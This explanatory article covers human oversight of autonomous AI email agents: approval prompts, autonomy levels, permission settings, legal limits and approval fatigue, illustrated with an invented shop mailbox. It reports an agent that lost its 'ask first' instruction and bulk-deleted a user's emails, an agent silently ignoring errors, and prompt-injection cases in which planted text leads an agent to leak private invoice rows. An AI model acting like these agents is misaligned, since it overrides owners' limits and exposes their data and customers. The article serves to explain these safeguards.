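# Human oversight and review of autonomous AI agents performing routine tasks

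## From drafts a person checks to messages an agent sends

Human oversight of AI agents is how people direct, approve, watch, correct and stop software that acts on their behalf. An AI agent chooses its own steps and takes actions in a person's accounts, such as sending or archiving a message. A drafting assistant only proposes text, which a person reads, edits and sends. The same language model can be used for both, but an agent's output may change something in the world before anyone has looked at it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) order such systems by the authority people give them, from recommendation, to reversible action under approval, to direct action.

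Email is a useful place to study the change. Most of the work is routine, so handing it to an agent saves a lot of time, but nobody can reliably take back a sent message.

### How agents came to send email

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, could use websites and calendars for its user. It asked permission before "taking actions of consequence", according to Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*, so its user had to stay near the screen. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could do less with email. A December 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar integrations* states that the integration could not create or modify emails.

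That changed within a year. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that in July 2026 Claude gained tools to draft, send and organise mail in Microsoft 365. Sending through Gmail followed in August. Schoon pointed out in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that a reply could now go out "sight-unseen", though the user still had to ask for it.

The personal agents released in autumn 2026 also start work unasked, and they keep running in the cloud after the user closes the app. According to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, Meta's Muse, released on 8 September, could send emails autonomously. OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*), and Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026)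 that by 2 December OpenAI was extending Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription and to users in Europe.

Agents said to act autonomously often still show a person the outgoing message at first. Muse asks its user for approval before steps such as sending an email, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Launches Muse, A Personal AI Agent That Can Handle Tasks* (2026). Anthropic told the same outlet for *Claude Duet* (2026) that it designed Duet to ask before it sends, pays, signs or deletes. OpenAI ships Dots with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. The reading and sorting that come before the message already happen unseen, and some products also let the user turn off the final check.

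### One email, two routes

Suppose a customer writes to a small lamp shop to say that one of her two lamps arrived cracked. She wants a replacement by Friday and asks what a third lamp would cost.

With a drafting assistant, the shop's owner opens the message, sees that it needs an answer and asks for a draft. The draft includes an apology, a promise of a new lamp by Friday and a price of $45. The owner knows that the courier won't come until Monday and that the price rose to $52 last week. She corrects the delivery date and the price, sends the reply and archives the thread. She has read both the customer's message and the reply that was sent.

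An agent goes through the same steps as a series of separate operations. Anthropic's list of tools in its Gmail connector includes tools to search threads, fetch a thread, label it, create a draft, reply, send and move a thread to the trash. (No tool is named for archiving, which in Gmail means removing the inbox label.) The agent fetches the customer's message and classifies it as one to answer, archive or escalate (hand the message or the decision to a person). If it answers, it writes the reply, sends it and archives the thread, and the action log records what the agent read, decided and did.

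Even reading can be risky for an agent, because the material may contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Futurism gave the example of a website that hackers build to trick a model into giving away the user's money. An inbox is more exposed than a web browser in one respect, since anyone who has the address can send the agent text. A planted instruction will usually make a drafting assistant with no other tools produce an odd draft, which the owner deletes, but it could make an agent forward or delete email.

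Product settings mostly govern the sending step. With an approval prompt, a person allows or refuses one action before it happens. A standing permission lets that kind of action run from then on without a prompt, and an automated action check, which is a separate model or rule, may then allow or block each action in the person's place. One product can offer all three. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude by default asks before each send, reply or forward. In Auto mode, these actions can run without asking unless an automated check flags them, and Anthropic adds that the check "can miss risky actions".

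| Step | Drafting assistant | Agent with an approval prompt before sending | Agent with standing permission to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Owner reads the customer's email | Owner sees nothing | Owner sees nothing |
| Classify | Owner decides whether to answer | Owner sees only escalated messages | Owner sees only escalated messages |
| Draft | Owner reads and edits the text | Owner sees nothing yet | Owner sees nothing |
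| Send | Owner presses send | Owner sees the finished reply and allows or refuses it | Owner sees nothing |
| Archive | Owner files the thread | Owner sees nothing | Owner sees nothing |

The middle column is weaker than it looks. An owner who approves a reply without opening the message it answers can judge whether it reads well, but not whether the customer asked for something else. If the agent decides that no reply is due, the prompt has no outgoing text to show her. In *Uma semana com os dots* (2026), a reporter for the Brazilian magazine Exame describes a week with Dots in which the agent took over inbox triage and did nearly everything, leaving the reporter to press the final delete button. A person who works this way still takes the last action but leaves most of the judgement behind it to the agent. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged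 a weakness in classification, where Duet can misjudge urgency.

### What editing a draft did

The lamp shop's owner edited the draft to correct a price and a date. In the same two minutes, she also made the text her own statement and learned that a lamp had arrived cracked. Editing catches errors, makes the sender the author and informs the sender. An agent that sends unread text removes all three, although the person who turns on automatic sending is probably thinking only about errors.

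When Claude gained its sending tool, Digital Trends observed that a badly worded draft is easy to fix in the compose window. Errors are harder to fix after the message is sent, so it helps to catch them early. Some of the owner's corrections may rely on information the agent doesn't have. For example, the owner may have learned the new price in a phone call with the supplier. If the price appears nowhere in the mailbox, a more capable model would not have had access to it either.

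Authorship matters because the recipient relies on the message. A customer who receives a message from the shop's own address can't tell whether anyone there has read it, and she will expect her lamp on Friday. Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people from the person who delegates, because affected people may bear consequences without having delegated anything and therefore need their own routes to notice, complaint and remedy. Some users raised a similar concern when Claude began to send mail. "Claude can apologize but not get your client back," one wrote, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*. A handful of posts doesn't measure general opinion, but this user correctly saw that the consequences fall on the client and on the person whose client it was.

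Editing email drafts keeps a person informed, which is easy to overlook because nobody edits email for that reason. An owner who edits replies to ten complaints about cracked lamps in a week will probably notice the pattern and suspect a bad batch. If an agent sends those replies without review, the owner may have no idea, even when every reply is good.

Each possible substitute restores part of what the owner got from checking drafts. An automated action check might stop the $45 quotation, but she wouldn't learn about the lamps from it. She would learn about them from a morning summary, though perhaps hours after the replies were sent. An approval prompt lets her decide whether to send a reply, and how much else it restores depends on how closely she reads.

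A fair objection is that this account overstates the benefits of the drafting assistant. Many people accept a suggested reply after a glance, and someone who sends every suggestion unread gains nothing from being able to edit it. A message that only confirms receipt offered little to catch or learn anyway. What is lost when an agent sends the messages itself depends on what people actually did with their drafts. For routine mail, they may have done less than the owner did with this one.

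### Five roles for the person

There are several arrangements between editing every message and seeing none. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five of them in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each after the role the user keeps. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, they describe how an agent with the same model and tools would handle the same request at each level. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, but the roles apply fairly easily to email.

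An operator directs the work, and the agent helps when called on. The owner is an operator when she uses her drafting assistant. Feng and colleagues recommend this role where errors have serious consequences, where a lack of involvement would raise questions of accountability, or where the user wants to build a skill.

A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. The owner might answer complaints herself and leave delivery questions to the agent, with both sets of drafts in a folder she can edit.

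A user acting as a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. The agent might ask her whether the shop replaces cracked lamps without a return, then write the replies itself. She may have no way to edit the text directly, but she can pause the agent and ask for changes by message. Her advice shapes what the shop tells its customers, though she may not see any of the replies.

The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot or may not continue alone, because it has failed, needs a password, or has reached an action that requires a signature. Feng and colleagues distinguish this from consulting using the example of a report's format. An agent with a consultant asks what the user wants from the format, while an agent with an approver picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. In the lamp shop, an agent with a consultant would ask "What should I offer her?", while an agent with an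 approver would present a finished offer with a button to approve it.

An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this arrangement may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound over many steps. They allow exceptions, such as a closed test environment or material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse, but ordinary customer email fits neither of these.

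Editors and approvers both see the text before it is sent, but an approver can press "allow" without reading it, while an editor has to read a sentence to rewrite it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver's role. The likely cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts that are nearly all harmless. Feng and colleagues also point out that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs none. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

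Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlling undersea machines. Different scales still use the same terms differently. In one reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI's role, so a system with "AI as a consultant" leaves the human in charge. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for a person who has largely handed control to the agent.

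### Several roles in one mailbox

A person can hold several of the five roles towards the same email agent in one morning. The lamp shop's owner could be an observer for newsletters, which the agent archives without showing her, and an approver for refunds. She could also be a consultant on the returns policy, and an operator when she writes to a difficult supplier with the agent suggesting phrases.

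Current products already control some actions more tightly than others. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*, Duet shows the user a message or payment before it goes ahead, refuses to trade stocks or move money between accounts even with the user's approval, and leaves other actions to an automated classifier. Dots use read-only tools for unprompted background research, so at that stage they can read mail but not send it. Anthropic's *Superhuman Mail*, a directory entry for another company's email program, lists automatic labelling, drafting and archiving as separate features.

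For this reason, a single grade for a whole product is of limited use to the person delegating tasks. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. These could help a company decide whose agents to connect to its own, but a mailbox owner needs to know the separate levels for sending and archiving. Zhu and Cai object more broadly to placing agents on one scale of autonomy, because it conflates a stronger model, better surrounding software, longer tasks and access to more consequential systems. The strength of a model does not determine what it is authorized to do.

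Feng and colleagues partly answer this objection by distinguishing autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. For software, agency depends heavily on its tools. An agent that can only apply labels but runs all night without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that can send, forward and delete email but asks before each step has more agency and less autonomy. The owner can therefore limit an agent by taking tools away or by requiring it to ask. The owner can change the second limit without changing the model's ability. One of Claude's Gmail settings, for example, determines whether a person reads each message before the same model sends it from the same mailbox.

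### The invented mailbox

A busier week at the lamp shop shows the scale of these choices. The figures below are all invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they stay the same from here on.

The mailbox receives 1,000 messages a week. The agent answers 600 of them, archives 350 without replying and escalates 50 to the owner. Six of the 600 replies contain a material error, meaning a mistake that would matter to the sender or the recipient, such as a wrong price or a promise nobody authorised. Seven of the 350 archived messages needed an answer. The agent is wrong in 1% of its replies and 2% of its archiving decisions. If the owner reads only the escalated messages, she sees one message in twenty.

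Writing a reply takes a person 4 minutes, so writing all 600 would take 40 hours. Reviewing a reply takes 40 seconds, so reviewing all 600 would take 6 hours 40 minutes. Reviewing every reply instead of writing it would therefore save 33 hours 20 minutes, so full review seems well worth doing.

The remaining assumption, that a reviewer spots one material error in three, weakens this somewhat. On average, a week of reading every reply stops two of the six errors and lets four through. The one-in-three rate wasn't measured, but a reviewer could plausibly do that badly. Forty seconds is enough to read perhaps 150 words at an ordinary pace. That covers a short reply but leaves little time for the customer's message or the price list, and a wrong price looks just like a right one unless the reviewer checks the list.

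The seven archived messages are silent errors, mistakes that produce no visible message, so reviewing all 600 replies would not reveal any of them. Silent errors also occur in real use. The Straits Times reported that a Meta employee set Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. In the shop's mailbox, the first sign of such an error may be a second, angrier message, if the customer sends one.

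The example has two limits. It gives no error rate for the owner's own writing, and a person who writes 600 replies a week will also misquote a price now and then, so the figures cannot show whether the agent is more or less accurate than she is. The counts of six and seven are also invented, and a real owner would start without either number. She could estimate them by sampled review, which means checking a chosen part of the finished work. To estimate the seven, she would have to sample the archive, where she has no other reason to look.

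## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

Before the agent handles any messages, the lamp shop's owner decides which actions it may take alone, which it must ask her about first, and which it may not take at all. To decide, she can list the actions and consider whether she can undo each one, how much harm an error would do, who receives the result, and whether it commits the shop to anything.

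### Listing what the agent can do

When deciding what an agent may do without asking, it is better to start from its tools than from the tasks its owner wants to hand over, such as answering customers and clearing out newsletters. An agent that misreads a message or follows a planted instruction can use any tool it has. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the directory entry for Claude's connector, lists 24 tools. The owner would expect the ones for replying and labelling, but perhaps not the ones for forwarding a message, marking it as spam or creating a filter. The list has no tool for permanent deletion, so she doesn't need to decide whether to allow that. Anthropic warns that it can't verify that connectors' tools in general "won't change", so she should recheck the list from time to time.

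She then has to distinguish between different uses of some tools. The agent can use the same reply tool to confirm that a parcel has left or to offer a full refund. That difference matters a great deal to the owner, but Claude's permission settings apply to the whole tool. Several of the hard cases below come from this mismatch.

### Four questions about each action

Bluehost's *AI Agent Permissions & Approval Prompts*, a help page from a web-hosting company, gives a common rule of thumb that an agent can usually do what is easy to undo but should ask before doing anything that is hard to undo. Reading and drafting therefore need no approval, while deleting does and sending usually does. This is a sensible first pass, but it puts a one-line confirmation of receipt in the same class as a refund, since the owner can't take back either. It also assumes that she will notice the mistakes she could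 undo. She can restore a wrongly archived complaint in a second, but only if she knows it was archived.

She also has to weigh the harm an error could do against the time it takes to approve the agent's work. On the invented figures, reading all 600 replies takes 6 hours 40 minutes and stops two material errors, or 3 hours 20 minutes per error. That is worthwhile only if an average error costs the shop more than those 3 hours 20 minutes of her time.

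Suppose that 120 of the replies state a price, promise a date or offer a refund, and that these contain five of the six errors. Reading the 120 takes 80 minutes. If she still spots one error in three, she needs 48 minutes of reading for each error she stops. The other 480 replies would take her 5 hours 20 minutes a week and contain only one error, so she would need 16 hours of reading, on average, to stop one. This split is invented, like the other figures, but it is plausible because a message with no price or promise contains fewer details that could be materially wrong.

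Who receives an agent's message matters partly because some recipients will point out mistakes. A regular customer who gets a puzzling reply will probably write back, while a stranger may buy elsewhere. A message to every past customer repeats one mistake hundreds of times. A reply mostly contains information its recipient already knows, but a forwarded thread may show a customer's address and complaint to someone who had no part in the conversation.

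The last question covers messages that bind the sender even when nothing in them is wrong. Engadget describes an example that OpenAI used to promote Dots. A tester's agent found that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared an invoice, and sent it after getting approval. Writing an invoice is routine, but sending one claims money from a client in the tester's name. The tester may have had a reason not to bill that month that didn't appear in the mailbox.

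### Sorting the lamp shop's mailbox

The table applies the four questions to the lamp shop. Another business could reasonably sort some of the rows differently.

| Action | Can she undo it? | What an error costs | Who receives it, and does it commit the shop? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Not entirely | Private details may stay in the agent's memory | Nobody; no | Alone |
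| Label a message or write a draft | Yes | Very little | Nobody; no | Alone |
| Archive newsletters and automatic notices | Yes | A missed notice | Nobody; no | Alone |
| Archive a customer's message | Yes, if she notices | A customer waits for an answer | Nobody; no | Alone only with later checks |
| Confirm receipt or give opening hours | No | A small correction | Customer; hardly | Alone |
| State a price, date or refund | No | The shop honours the offer or withdraws it | Customer; yes | After approval |
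| Write to a new address or forward a thread | No | Disclosure or embarrassment | Outsider; sometimes | After approval |
| Create a filter | Yes, but it keeps working until she does | The same silent error, repeated | Nobody; no | After approval |
| Move mail to the trash | Yes, for 30 days in Gmail | A lost record | Nobody; no | After approval |
| Delete permanently, change a password, send bank details | No | Possibly severe | Varies | Forbidden |

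Archiving is the hardest case. Gmail keeps an archived message, so the action passes the usual test, but seven of the 350 messages the agent archives each week needed an answer. According to Anthropic's directory, Superhuman Mail's automatic archiving moves low-priority emails out of the inbox "without deleting them". The owner won't lose a message this way, but she can still overlook one that needs an answer. If she approved each archiving decision, she would face 350 prompts a week, most of them about newsletters. A better compromise is to let the agent archive mail only from senders she has listed as automatic. It can label the other messages it would have archived "no reply needed" and leave them in the inbox, where she can skim the subject lines. She could widen the permission once she has checked enough of the agent's decisions by sampled review.

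A routine reply can make a promise without appearing to. "Sorry about the lamp, we'll put it right" reads as courtesy, but a customer may fairly take it as an offer of a replacement. If the agent decides which replies are routine, it will send some of these without asking. A rule that holds for approval any reply containing a currency sign, a date or the word "refund" would catch many harmless messages and still miss this sentence. The owner could instead write a few fixed replies and let the agent send only those without asking. She wouldn't have to check their wording each time, but the agent could still pick the wrong reply for a message.

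The owner can't fully undo letting the agent read her mail, though reading looks like the safest action on the list. Agents such as Dots and Duet keep memories of what they have read, and disconnecting the mailbox doesn't erase those memories. A mailbox also tends to contain bank statements and password-reset links that an agent answering questions about lamps doesn't need. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, the university's guidance for users of an Anthropic agent, recommends keeping financial records, passwords and personal documents out of the folders the agent can open. The owner could do something similar by connecting the agent to the shop's email account and keeping her personal mail in another.

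A filter is a rule that Gmail itself applies to future mail. If the agent creates one that archives everything from a courier, Gmail will keep hiding the courier's notices of failed deliveries even after the owner has switched the agent off, and the agent's action log will show only that it created the filter. Requiring the owner's approval for each new filter would take little of her time, because she will rarely want one.

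Forbidding an action can be safer than requiring approval for it, because people approve nearly everything. InfoQ (2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many of those approvals were surely right, since most prompts concern harmless steps, but an owner in the habit of approving may approve the one request that would empty the trash. A ban works even when she isn't paying attention, and it inconveniences her little for actions she would want perhaps twice a year, because she can do those herself.

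### What current products let the owner set

Users can apply most of the table in Claude's Gmail connector. They can disable a tool to forbid an action, or set it to "Always ask" where that option is available. On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators decide whether members may let actions such as sending run without a prompt.

The default for sending mail has changed since the feature appeared. In August 2026, 9to5Google and Digital Trends both reported that Claude would ask for approval before sending unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's help page still described that default without qualification in late October, but by late November the company had added the words "outside Auto mode". Auto mode was becoming the default over the same weeks. An update of 22 October to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions in most Claude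 apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in Auto mode from the following week.

An owner on one of those plans who has never changed the setting may therefore have an agent that sends mail after an automated check, without her approval. Anyone who learned the default from the August coverage would expect the agent to ask first. She can choose Manual mode or "Always ask" if she knows she needs to.

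Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* is more cautious than that default. It advises users of the browser agent to stay close, or consider approving each action, when the work involves money, important files or "messages sent as you". The guide also describes standing permissions for a whole website, under which Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. This is a coarse setting for webmail, since a single permission for the site could cover both labelling and sending messages.

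When dots do research unprompted, they are limited to read-only work, and the owner can't lift that limit even with Custom Rules, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Checks that the user schedules follow different rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Changing passwords and permanently deleting data require explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

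Search Engine Journal also reports that Dots, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, share app permissions. An owner who loosens a permission for a quick job in ChatGPT may therefore loosen it for the agent that works overnight.

Accounts differ on whether Claude Duet asks before sending every message. NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, like other launch coverage, reports that it does. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, which summarises Anthropic's own account of the safeguards, reports that Duet asks only before sending "potentially sensitive" messages. This narrower version is probably accurate, because it comes from the more detailed report and fits Anthropic's statement there that approval fatigue is a serious issue and that the company will keep adjusting when Duet asks. An owner should assume that Duet may send a message it classes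 as harmless without showing it to her.

Help Net Security adds a ban on entering someone else's account to Duet's outright bans on trading stocks and moving money between accounts. Payments and new accounts need fresh approval every time, but Anthropic forbids both in its Chrome agent. The company evidently has no fixed view of which actions are too dangerous to delegate, and an owner who switches between its products can't assume that her old limits still apply.

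Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes a much stricter default. Its Work agent stops for approval before anything that "creates, modifies, sends, posts, or deletes" in a connected system. In the lamp shop, this would mean 600 prompts a week for replies, and another 350 if archiving counts as a modification. Few owners would read 950 prompts a week carefully, and many would look for a way to turn them off.

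As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking for approval, according to Anthropic. The company counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, such as one that allows every Python program. A Python program can do almost anything the user can, so such a rule is broader than it looks. Anthropic published these figures to argue for Auto mode, and they concern programmers, not shopkeepers. Still, "always allow replies" has the same fault as "always allow Python", because it names a tool without limiting what the agent does with it.

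### An instruction the agent lost

In February 2026 an agent deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails, although she had told it to ask first. Yue directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes her posts about the incident.

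Yue had spent some weeks testing OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, on what she called a "toy inbox", where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She then asked it for the same kind of suggestions on her real inbox, which was far larger, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. By Yue's account, her instruction disappeared during compaction. The agent then began deleting mail in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed every process.

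The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction and had saved a new "hard rule" to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it is the same kind of safeguard as the instruction that had just failed, because it works only if it is in the model's context when needed and the model follows it.

The explanation is Yue's own, and part of it remains unsettled. Another user suggested that the agent might have had other instructions telling it to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something. Under either explanation, the safeguard was one written instruction among others. Weeks of successful testing couldn't have exposed the problem she described, because the toy inbox was never large enough to trigger compaction. Trying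 an agent on fifty messages before giving it a whole mailbox could miss the same problem.

### Why a software limit is different

An instruction in a prompt is part of the text the model uses to choose its next step. Compacting the context can remove the instruction, a later message can contradict it, and a prompt injection can override it. A limit enforced by software doesn't depend on that text. If the agent has read-only access to a mailbox, it can't delete a message, whatever text is in its context.

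Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could make without permission to delete anything. With read-only access, the agent's attempts to delete would have failed after it lost the instruction, and Yue might have received a confusing report. The lamp shop's owner can apply the same idea to each row of the table by giving the agent only the access it needs for that task.

Two companies may be enforcing limits on the same mailbox, and the owner should know which limits each one enforces. Anthropic notes that when she connects Gmail to Claude, Google's consent screen mentions permission to send email. Once she agrees, Google allows Claude to send email, and Anthropic's software determines whether each message needs her approval. If Anthropic changes that software or its default, Google's permission stays the same, so she may not see a new consent screen alerting her to the change.

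Duet is restricted both by instructions to the model and by the design of the software around it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic instructs Duet never to share credentials, even when someone asks. Duet also can't read the passwords the user enters, because the user types them into a form that encrypts them and passes them straight to the browser, bypassing the model. The instruction still has some use for passwords that might turn up elsewhere, such as in an old email, but the form protects the rest whether or not the model obeys. Similarly, the card on which the user approves an action is outside the model, so text in a web page can't make the model press "allow".

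Access limits can also reduce how many questions a person has to answer. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, where the agent can write files in its own workspace but has no network access by default. Permission prompts then fell by 84%, according to InfoQ. The figure is Anthropic's own and comes from coding, where much of the work can be done in a closed workspace. An email agent has to reach outsiders to be useful, so its owner can't expect as large a reduction. She could still get some of the benefit by letting the agent reply only to people who have written to the shop.

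Software limits are good at checking which tool the agent is using but poor at judging what a message means. For example, they can block every reply to a new address but can't reliably block every unauthorised promise. A limit on one route may also leave another open. If the owner disables the connector's sending tool but lets the agent use a browser in which she is logged in to Gmail, the agent may still be able to send email there.

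The timing of a permission request also matters. Researchers reported flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings file take effect before the user had decided whether to trust the project, so an attacker could have used the file to run a command at startup. InfoQ reports that Anthropic fixed this by reading such files only after the user decides.

The owner still needs instructions for everything software can't express, such as tone, or which complaints deserve an apology. It is sensible to put preferences in the prompt and use permissions to enforce any rule she couldn't accept the agent breaking. OpenAI appears to work this way with its own long-running agents. Its developer post *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists sandboxing, a separate identity for each agent, automatic review and outside control services among the company's measures.

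### Limits the owner doesn't set

The law limits what the owner can hand over to the agent, whatever her settings. In its guidance, Dartmouth tells staff and students that they are responsible for anything Claude does on their behalf, "including messages sent". A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for a business in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare afterwards, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline refused his claim. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy, even though another page of the website stated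 it correctly. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also concerned a chatbot on a website, not an email agent. But a customer has, if anything, more reason to believe an email from the lamp shop's own address than a chatbot on a website. When the owner asks whether a reply commits the shop, she should therefore include statements that nobody meant as an offer, because a wrong description of the returns policy could cost her as much as a refund she never authorised.

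In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but under the first two the person affected must still be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Refusing someone credit or a job may well have such effects, while telling them that a parcel is late does not. Article 22 can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score.

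Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. These aims are sensible for an email agent too, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Ordinary customer email isn't on the list, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read the shop's replies before they go out.

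Job applications can change the legal position. If the shop advertises for an assistant and the owner sets the agent to filter the applications, she is using it for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. If the agent archives an application she hasn't read, that may also count as an automated decision under the GDPR. The agent uses the same tool to archive applications and newsletters, so she can't use that tool's permission settings to allow one and block the other. She would do better to have the agent escalate every application to her.

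## Approving messages before they go out

The lamp shop's owner has set the agent to ask for her approval before it sends a reply involving prices, promised dates, refunds or new addresses. These prompts protect her only if she notices a reply's errors before she presses "allow". Studies of software testers and doctors in similar positions suggest that she will miss most errors, although she can catch more by changing how many prompts she gets and what they show her.

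### What a proper check involves

To judge a reply, the owner has to read the message it answers, check the reply's facts against a separate source, check the recipient and any attachments, and consider what the reply commits the shop to. The times below are invented and assume a customer's message of about 80 words and a reply of about 70.

| Check | What the owner does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Reads it and notes what the customer asked for | 20 seconds |
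| Reply | Reads it against those questions | 20 seconds |
| Facts | Opens the price list and the order, and looks up the courier's delivery days | 50 seconds |
| Recipient and attachments | Reads the full address and opens each file | 15 seconds |
| Commitments | Asks what the shop will owe if the customer takes every sentence literally | 15 seconds |

The full check takes two minutes, while a 40-second review leaves only enough time to read both messages once. If the owner gave all 600 replies the full check, she would spend 20 hours a week on it, half the time she would need to write them herself. She would still save 20 hours a week, but not the 33 hours 20 minutes expected from the shorter review.

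She can skip some of these steps by relying on memory. She corrected the price in the draft about the cracked lamp without opening the list. Someone covering for her during a holiday would have needed to look up the price, but at 40 seconds a reply, they probably wouldn't have done so.

Memory doesn't help with an attachment that the agent has just made. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from a vendor contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the approval request shows that the file holds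 the rows the user wanted to keep private, so the user would have to open the file or trace how the agent made it to find out.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Before Anthropic made Auto mode the default in Claude Code, it tested how well people read the prompts that Auto mode would replace. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured.

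Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts.

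Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but differences between the testers could also contribute. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If people who click quickly were also more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, some of the decline would reflect their habits rather than fatigue. Fatigue is still the likelier main cause. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic noticed the problem among real users within weeks of launching Claude Code with prompts.

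Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a little above the 93% in the company's earlier count. A high rate alone doesn't prove poor oversight, since approving 97% of requests would be correct if that many were harmless. But in the experiment, everyone received a request they should have refused, and 86% approved it. Clear danger seems to have lowered the approval rate by only about 11 percentage points, although the comparison is rough because the testers and everyday users were different people.

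Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents before starting work. A plan arrives once, in ordinary prose, when changing course is still easy, so people have a reason and an opportunity to read it. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% is better evidence that people pay attention to plans than that they find the errors in them.

Some people stop answering prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, includes 80 in which actions ran without review. Some of these users had accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.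 In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. People chose to write these reports, so the reports can explain why users give up on prompts but can't show how many do.

A long run of approvals is also poor evidence of what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the lamp shop's owner approves forty refunds in a row and the agent then offers to stop asking about refunds, she should recall how many of them she checked.

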